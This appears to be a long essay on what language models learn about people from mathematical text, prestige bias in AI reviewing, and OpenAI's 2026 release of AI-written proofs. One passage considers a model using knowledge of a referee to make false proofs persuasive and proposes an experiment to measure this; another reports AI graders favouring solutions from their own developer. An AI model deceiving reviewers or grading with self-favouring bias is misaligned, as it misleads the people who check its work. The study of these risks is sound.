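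Human reviewing may show a similar bias. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) compared ICLR submissions that had received equal scores. Less prestigious authors were at a 3.4-point disadvantage when a preprint made them identifiable, but only 0.2 points when it didn't. Models may have absorbed this preference from human writing, but these experiments don't show whether people or models are more biased, because none compares them on the same manuscripts.

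A model biased towards famous institutions may have learned an inaccurate stereotype of academic life. Howell and colleagues asked another OpenAI model to write CVs for their invented authors. It gave permanent posts far more often to people at the prestigious universities, the reverse of the real pattern in the United States, where such posts are more common at less research-intensive universities. It also exaggerated the gender gap, giving permanent posts to 31% of women and 55% of men, compared with real figures of about 41% and 54%.

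A model could learn some of this from mathematics papers alone. Mathematicians list their affiliations in them and cite some people's theorems with much more admiration than others'. A model would more likely get its idea of the resources of a university in Lagos from elsewhere. Mathlib records who wrote each file and includes theorems named after people, but it contains little else about anyone's standing.

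### What readers and referees accept

A model doesn't need information about referees' identities to predict what they accept. The citation-trained judge described earlier could usually tell highly rated conference submissions from poorly rated ones, so models can learn something about referees' preferences. According to the overview in *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026), AI reviewers respond to a paper's quality, but they use a narrower range of ratings than people do and favour polished text.

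The evidence from mathematics mostly concerns marking. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the marks that two open models gave with human marks. The correlation was about 0.48 for programming but almost exactly zero for mathematics. The models gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers, which left little variation to correlate with the human marks, so the result doesn't show that they failed completely.

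Olympiad proofs leave more room for disagreement. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested three models as markers of solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, giving them a marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked answer. OpenAI's o4-mini came closest to the human marks, but it clearly favoured solutions by OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 also favoured them, by 8.1%, while OpenAI's o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer points. The researchers suspected that disorganised solutions confused the models and lowered some marks. All three models are now well behind the best ones.

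A model could mark proofs perfectly and still fail to predict how readers will judge them. If a proof has a subtle gap that most referees would miss, the model should reject it when marking but predict that referees will accept it. A researcher could test these predictions by mixing published proofs that later turned out to be wrong with proofs whose errors a referee caught, then asking the model which errors got past the referees.

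Papers reveal much more than formal libraries about which steps readers will accept without proof. A model trained on papers could learn that number theorists accept a standard estimate without proof but want to see the proof of an unusual one. It would learn less about rejection, because referees' reports are usually private.

### How people think and go wrong

A student who believes that a decimal with more digits is always larger will say that 0.35 is greater than 0.4. A teacher who recognises this belief can predict that the student will also say that 0.125 is greater than 0.3. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) trained language models to make this kind of prediction.

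One method generates wrong answers together with the misconceptions that might explain them. It looks for pairs in which the misconception leads to the answer and can also be inferred from it. Training on these examples made models better at giving the wrong answer a misconception would produce, and at working out the misconception behind a wrong answer. The wrong options they wrote for multiple-choice questions also became more like those written by experts.

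*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes other models trained to predict students' errors. This special training shows that language models can learn how students go wrong, but not how much they pick up from mathematical text without it. Textbooks warn about common mistakes, and homework forums contain many real ones. But a formal library contains no false proofs, so a model trained only on one would have no examples of people's mistakes.

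These studies are about students, and professional mathematicians make different kinds of mistakes. A researcher might rely on a published lemma that is false, or assume that an argument for one case also works for the next. Such mistakes seldom appear in papers because authors try to remove them before publication. Corrections and later papers that repair a proof record some of them.

Predicting an error often requires keeping track of what somebody believes while knowing it is false. Psychologists test this ability with a *false belief task*. For example, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a shelf. Someone who understands Anna's situation will expect her to look in the drawer. The same ability would let a model predict that a reader who doesn't know a counterexample will trust a false lemma.

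Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave such tasks to two families of open models at different stages of training. Models did better than chance only if they were large enough and had been trained on enough text, and the ability appeared fairly late in training. It was also fragile, since the word "thinks" made models more likely to attribute a false belief to someone who had seen where the object was. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an OLMo 2 model did better than chance only after 12.5% of its training data. These models learned from general web text, so the results don't show whether training on mathematical text alone would be enough.

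### Recognising people and influencing them

A system that can identify a referee may not be able to predict what would change the referee's mind. It can also influence people without using any information about them as individuals. Howell and colleagues mention a randomised trial at ICLR in 2025, in which 27% of reviewers updated their reviews after getting feedback from a language model. They may have done so simply because the feedback was useful.

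The safety case against giving AI systems models of humans is mainly that a system could use them to influence people even when it is wrong. Mathematics would be a good place to test this, because a proof assistant can settle which proofs are correct. Suppose volunteers check a set of proofs, some with hidden errors, and a language model writes an explanation of each. The model first reads either the volunteer's own papers or, for half the volunteers, papers by someone else in the same field. If people miss more errors when the model has read their own work, it has used knowledge of them to make false proofs more convincing.

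A model that could predict what mathematicians overlook would be more worrying than one that could name authors. To get a false proof past a referee, a system mainly needs to know which steps people don't check, and these may be much the same for everyone in a field. But the evidence is strongest for naming authors and much weaker for predicting oversights.

### The missing experiment

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have trained a model only on mathematics, or only on formal proofs, and then tested what it knew about people. Some models described as mathematical started from much broader material. For example, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Llemma*, 2023) built Llemma by training the programming model Code Llama further on mathematical text.

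Gupta (2026), in *ArXiv-to-Model*, came closer by training a 1.36-billion-parameter model from scratch on arXiv papers in mathematics, computer science and physics. Gupta removed the references and describes the initial training as purely scientific, although the listed training data also includes OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages. Gupta mainly tested how well the model predicted unseen scientific text and did not test its social knowledge.

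Meta's science model Galactica showed a preference for stereotypes. *Galactica* (2022) reports that, in pairs of sentences, the model gave the more stereotypical one the higher probability 60.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The model's scores for stereotypes about race and social class were lower than those of two general-purpose models, but still well above 50%. Scientific text therefore seems to contain fewer stereotypes than the web, though the models also differed in other ways, and a scientific corpus covers far more than mathematics.

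A proper experiment would use models of the same size that train on the same amount of text and differ only in what the text contains:

| Training text | What it could teach about people |
|---|---|
| Papers as published | Names, affiliations, prose and choice of results |
| The same papers with random codes for names and affiliations | Prose and choice of results |
| The same theorems and proofs in Lean, without comments or meaningful names | Choice of results and proofs |
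| Random theorems that a program generated and proved | Almost nothing |

Every model would then take the same tests for all four kinds of knowledge. Since some models would never have seen a name, the authorship test should have them judge whether two texts have the same author. Suppose the models score 80%, 72%, 56% and 55% on one of the tests, in the order of the table. Names and affiliations would then account for 8 points, prose for 16 and the human choice of theorems and proofs for only 1.

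*Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a similar design to compare models trained with and without documents related to biological weapons. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) discusses training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe" to see how this affects the models' understanding of other minds. Deleting these words wouldn't be enough in mathematics, because a paper can reveal what its author expects readers to believe just by leaving out a step.

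The models would need to be fairly large. OLMo 2 models train on about four trillion tokens or more, and 12.5% of that is at least 500 billion, nearly ten times the 52 billion in Gupta's initial training set. A small mathematical model might fail a false belief task simply because it was trained on too little text, so the experiment would need a general-purpose model of the same size, trained on the same amount, that passes the tests.

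There isn't nearly enough formal mathematics for this, so a language model would have to translate papers into Lean. The translations could reflect the model's own habits, such as how it divides proofs into lemmas. The researchers could reduce this problem by having the same model rewrite the proofs of the random theorems too.

A model that has read only Lean also can't understand a story in English about Anna's keys. Researchers could then give all the models the same short English course and measure how many examples each needs before it passes the tests. The course would contain information about people, so only the differences between models would count. If the Lean model learned no faster than the one trained on random theorems, supporters of STEM AI would have their first direct evidence that people's choice of theorems reveals little about how people think.

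## What AI systems choose and produce in mathematical research

In 2026, AI systems solved many problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Researchers have to decide what to work on, which approach to try, what to prove along the way and how to write it up. A system's own results could therefore reveal more about its taste than its ratings of other people's theorems. But people made some of these decisions for the systems, and it is often hard to find out which ones.

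The largest collection of results, which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, consists of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share of fully solved problems at 63%, with special cases solved for another 27%. Only 21% of the 372 results are counterexamples, so the model did more than refute conjectures that a search could disprove.

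### Who chose the problems

The model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The model tried to solve problems it was given rather than exploring mathematics to find its own.

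*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI's announcement of the release, described the computing time, the Lean proofs and the advice the company had taken from mathematicians, but didn't explain who drew up the list of problems, or how. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also complained that outsiders knew neither the procedure nor how OpenAI had trained the model.

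OpenAI's earlier statements give only hints about how the problems were chosen. In August, it explained in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its system had generated the arguments while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs, but that account covers only the proofs. In September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, it credited a newer model with resolving more than 100 "long-standing" open problems, which implies that people had posed them before the model existed.

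Many of the October problems also have well-known human origins. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 103 groups of results in computer science, combinatorics and nearby fields. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed. Another shows that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane if points exactly one unit apart must have different colours. Since the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians have asked how many colours this requires.

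A system without any taste can produce interesting mathematics if people choose the problems. Suppose mathematicians care about 3,800 of the 4,000 problems on a list and find the other 200 dull. If a model solves 9% of the interesting problems and 20% of the dull ones, because the dull ones are easier, it will solve 342 interesting problems and 40 dull ones. About 90% of its results will be interesting because 95% of the problems on the list are, even though the model solves dull problems at a higher rate.

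Low costs also make taste less necessary. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro reasoning, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million. A mathematician has to choose problems carefully because each may take years, but a company that can pay for 4,000 attempts can let nine-tenths of them fail, so it doesn't need a model that can pick out the worthwhile ones in advance.

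One of the results shows how much of a theorem's interest can come from its history. The Fourier transform breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, and since the 1960s the best known method had taken about *n* log *n* steps for *n* numbers. The new method takes *n* times (log *n*)^0.9999999999999 steps, "give or take some 9's", according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). For a trillion numbers, the two formulas differ by less than one part in a trillion. Aaronson, a computer scientist, doesn't expect anyone to use the method in practice, but includes it among the results he will follow most closely. The result matters because people had failed to beat *n* log *n* for about sixty years. A system that knew only the two formulas would have little reason to prefer the new one.

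### What was left for the model to choose

Even when people choose the problem, a model may be able to choose the exact statement, the method and the supporting results. The numbers in some of Fortnow's titles are probably examples. Researchers have long asked how quickly a computer can multiply two *n* × *n* matrices, and the new answer is about *n*^(9/4) steps. Presumably 9/4 is the lowest exponent the model's method could reach.

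The model's result about the Riemann zeta function is similar. The zeros of this function control how regularly the primes are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. The model proved that there are none in the outer eighth on either side, so the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x* to the power 7/8. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who calls this a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. The model therefore reached a statement that human experts didn't expect to be a stopping point. But its argument may simply have gone no further, and OpenAI acknowledges that the result didn't come from its standard procedure.

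The model made a more substantial choice of method in its work on Hilbert's tenth problem. The original problem asks for an algorithm that can tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists, but the same question about fractions remained open. The obvious plan was to extend the 1970 result by finding a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof does not need such a formula and relies instead on two other new theorems from the same release.

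Choosing those two theorems as intermediate steps takes judgment, and a human author would get credit for it. But the judgment is limited, because a theorem is worth proving here if it helps with Hilbert's tenth problem, and choosing it doesn't require deciding whether that problem is worth solving. Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the release cite the zeta function result. This shows that the result is useful in the model's other work, but Shor's test of a worthwhile research direction was whether a different field turns out to need it.

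Published prompts would help show how many of these choices the model made. If a prompt only states Hilbert's tenth problem, the model has to choose the intermediate steps itself, but if it suggests using elliptic curves, the prompt's writer has already made part of that choice. Prompts are public for only ten results, so outsiders can't check this for most of the others.

People may also see research taste in a model that solves a mathematician's problem and then, without further instructions, works through the same mathematician's related problems. Such a model would show initiative and an ability to recognise where a successful method might work again, which is an important part of research. But the mathematician had already decided that the related problems were worth solving, and a program could find them by searching for the author's name or following citations.

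To test for taste, a researcher could mix the mathematician's problems with others that are equally close to the solved one but pointless, such as special cases that nobody would ask about. A model with taste should skip most of the pointless ones. Models might do poorly on this test, because the judge in Gangloff's study was not much better than chance at telling real theorems from machine-written variants. However, that judge was a 2024 model, much weaker than the one behind the October release. A measure called TasteVal covers taste in machine-learning experiments, but not in mathematics.

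An even harder test would leave out the list. Much of modern research is working out what to ask, and a model could be excellent at answering questions without being able to ask good ones. Researchers could have a model propose problems in a field, mix them with problems that mathematicians had recently proposed but not yet published, and ask specialists which they would most like to see solved. The specialists would need plenty of time to assess the problems, since the raters in Mishra and colleagues' survey gave a high score to a problem that made little sense.

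### Rankings of open problems

Leech and colleagues report that the October release apparently solves 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models on the website Proof Atlas. How impressive the release looks depends partly on how one ranks the problems.

If OpenAI's list of 4,000 problems included all 500 of these highly ranked ones, the model solved 18% of them and got results on 282 of the other 3,500, or about 8%. If the list included fewer of the 500, the model's success rate on those it did include was even higher. Either way, the success rate was at least twice as high on highly ranked problems as on the rest, which is surprising if important problems are harder.

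The model's own preferences are an unlikely explanation, since it worked on the problems it was given. Famous problems have large literatures, with many partial results that a model can combine. OpenAI may also have spent more effort on them, as it did on the zeta function, or been more willing to publish partial progress on them. The two ways of counting problems may also differ, because one entry on Proof Atlas could correspond to several of OpenAI's.

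A ranking made by AI models also isn't independent of human opinion. Models learn which problems are important from surveys, introductions and prize announcements. Gangloff found that his judge's clearest advantage over a formula was its knowledge of the canon. The canon includes the most famous open problems as well as famous theorems, so the Proof Atlas ranking could be mostly a summary of what mathematicians have written. Agreement between several models wouldn't add much, because they were trained on many of the same texts.

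One could instead rank problems by how often papers mention them. This ranking is easier to interpret than an AI model's, because each mention is a choice by an identifiable author. But authors mention problems for many reasons besides taste. For years, computer scientists proved theorems that began "assuming the Unique Games Conjecture", and each one added to the conjecture's count. The conjecture was important to them partly because it was useful to assume, and they would have had the same reason to mention a conjecture they found ugly. Old problems and problems in large fields also get more mentions.

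Epoch AI relies more openly on people's judgment, asking mathematicians for their opinions when it assigns open problems to levels of importance. All three methods can rank only problems that somebody has already posed. An excellent new question from a model would at first have no mentions or reputation, so a ranking based on either would put it last.

### How AI proofs differ from human ones

The proofs themselves are better evidence of a model's habits, because there are many ways to prove a theorem. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib. The study also included three smaller AI-written collections and two human research projects. Lean users mostly write short commands, which Lean expands into a complete proof and then checks step by step. Aryal compiled all the projects with the same version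 of Mathlib and measured the expanded proofs.

He was especially interested in repetition. If the same reasoning occurs several times in a proof, the author can prove it once and reuse it. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 symbols with every repetition written out and 400 with every repeated piece shared. The possible saving is 600 symbols, so a version with 562 symbols achieves 73% of it and one with 814 achieves 31%.

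Part of the difference between Aryal's percentages for Mathlib and for the AI-written proofs comes from automated commands, which can generate long, repetitive proofs that nobody would write by hand. When Aryal looked only at proofs without these commands, the gap was smaller, with 86% for Mathlib and 55% for the AI-written proofs.

OpenAI's proofs also contain many intermediate claims that make the proofs longer. An intermediate claim saves space only if the proof uses it often enough, and one used only once adds length. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Some of these claims can still help a reader follow the argument.

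Aryal also found that the mix of steps in OpenAI's proofs was 5.8 times as far from Mathlib's as random samples of Mathlib were from the rest of the library. When he counted the output of each automated command as a single step, the ratio fell to between 3.4 and 3.9. Some of the remaining difference could be due to subject matter, which he didn't control for. OpenAI's proofs are also longer, mostly because they use more automation. Without the automation, they are no more repetitive than Mathlib's.

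Mathlib is a demanding standard because volunteers review its proofs and often rewrite ones that already work. This polishing may explain some of the gap between Mathlib and the AI-written proofs, so research code that people write for a single project would be a fairer comparison.

The models may have learned what a good proof looks like despite this difference. A proof assistant accepts a repetitive proof as readily as an elegant one, so training a model to get proofs accepted doesn't encourage it to tidy them. People tidy their proofs because they or their colleagues will have to read and maintain the file. One could test whether the models have learned good style by asking them to rewrite the same proofs for Mathlib and repeating the measurements.

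Aryal's findings also bear on the argument by Barkeshli and colleagues that even extremely fast AI agents would need definitions that keep proofs short. That may be true of proofs with 10¹⁰⁰ steps, but a proof can contain many unnecessary steps and still take a computer only minutes to check. A system that needs little compute for each step may stop compressing its proofs long before a person would.

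Ordinary prose papers raise similar problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even an approximate answer slightly better than a standard method gives is too hard to find efficiently. Her husband, Aaronson, published her first reactions to the model's proof.

Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without help from an AI system. The paper named earlier results without explaining how they could apply despite known obstacles, and many of its citations were irrelevant. Another OpenAI model had to piece together a clear statement of what one of the main components achieved from claims scattered around the paper. The component is a new kind of code, a way of writing down an answer with enough redundancy that a few random checks reveal errors. She called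 it "alien craziness" and still thought there might be a proof using a different code that she considers natural.

Moshkovitz was making a judgment of taste when she used the word "natural", since she wasn't saying that the model's code didn't work. Her reaction suggests that the model wasn't simply imitating what specialists would have tried when it chose its method. But she was writing on the night of the release, and mathematicians sometimes come to find a strange construction natural after using it for a few years. She also thought there was a lot to learn from the model's construction.

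If developers train later models on hundreds of papers with irrelevant citations like these, those models will learn from a less reliable record of what mathematicians value. OpenAI has promised to improve the citations and exposition in future releases.

### Whether the results need human interest

Mathematicians disagreed about whether the October results were worth having. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson quotes this sentence and compares it to Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those bizarre identities.

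Taken literally, the sentence is wrong about many of the problems. For example, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed one of them in 2007, asking roughly whether a quantum computer can efficiently carry out every operation on its quantum bits if it can ask a suitable oracle yes-or-no questions. The model proved that it can.

Someone who publishes an open problem may want more than the answer, because a good problem gives students something to learn from and often leads to new methods, as van der Waerden's theorem did for Szemerédi and Furstenberg. If a model solves the problem with a proof nobody understands, mathematicians have less reason to work on it, even though they have not yet gained the understanding they hoped for. Olle Häggström noted in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026) that several of the solved problems were percolation problems he had worked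 hard on during the 1990s and early 2000s. Percolation is the study of how random connections form large clusters.

Aaronson rejects the idea that companies should leave open problems to mathematicians. He sees no argument that this would benefit the public rather than mathematicians' careers, and thinks anyone should be free to solve them. This restriction would also be impossible to enforce once anyone with a subscription can use a model that can solve these problems. He wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, and expects practical uses to follow once people understand the new ideas. The only alternative he mentions is to leave the understanding and the applications to AI models as well.

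How much a result is worth before anyone understands it depends partly on what people expected. One of the October papers shows that random choices don't help programs that have very little memory, which Aaronson says nobody seriously doubted. If experts were 99% sure, the answer gave them only about 0.015 bits of information, so nearly all the value must lie in the method. The answer to Aaronson and Kuperberg's question was the opposite of what most experts expected. If they had given it a 20% probability, learning it gave them 2.3 bits, even if they never read the proof. Moshkovitz could similarly feel vindicated that the Unique Games Conjecture was true, because many of her colleagues had doubted it.

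Both kinds of value still involve people, who either learn a fact they wanted to know or gain a method they can use. Even if a theorem is valuable because it helps to prove other theorems, whether or not anybody is interested, we still have to explain why the theorems at the end of the chain are valuable. In the October release, those theorems mostly solved problems that people had posed.

The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the situation "the beginning, not the completion", according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has offered to pay for workshops and conferences where people try to understand the main results. Tao had already predicted a division of labour in June, in a magazine article quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). In what Tao called "big mathematics", people in large collaborations would do the creative parts and AI systems would do most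 of the technical work. Moshkovitz imagined a similar mathematical world, "heavenly" for people with ideas that AI could help to check and carry out.
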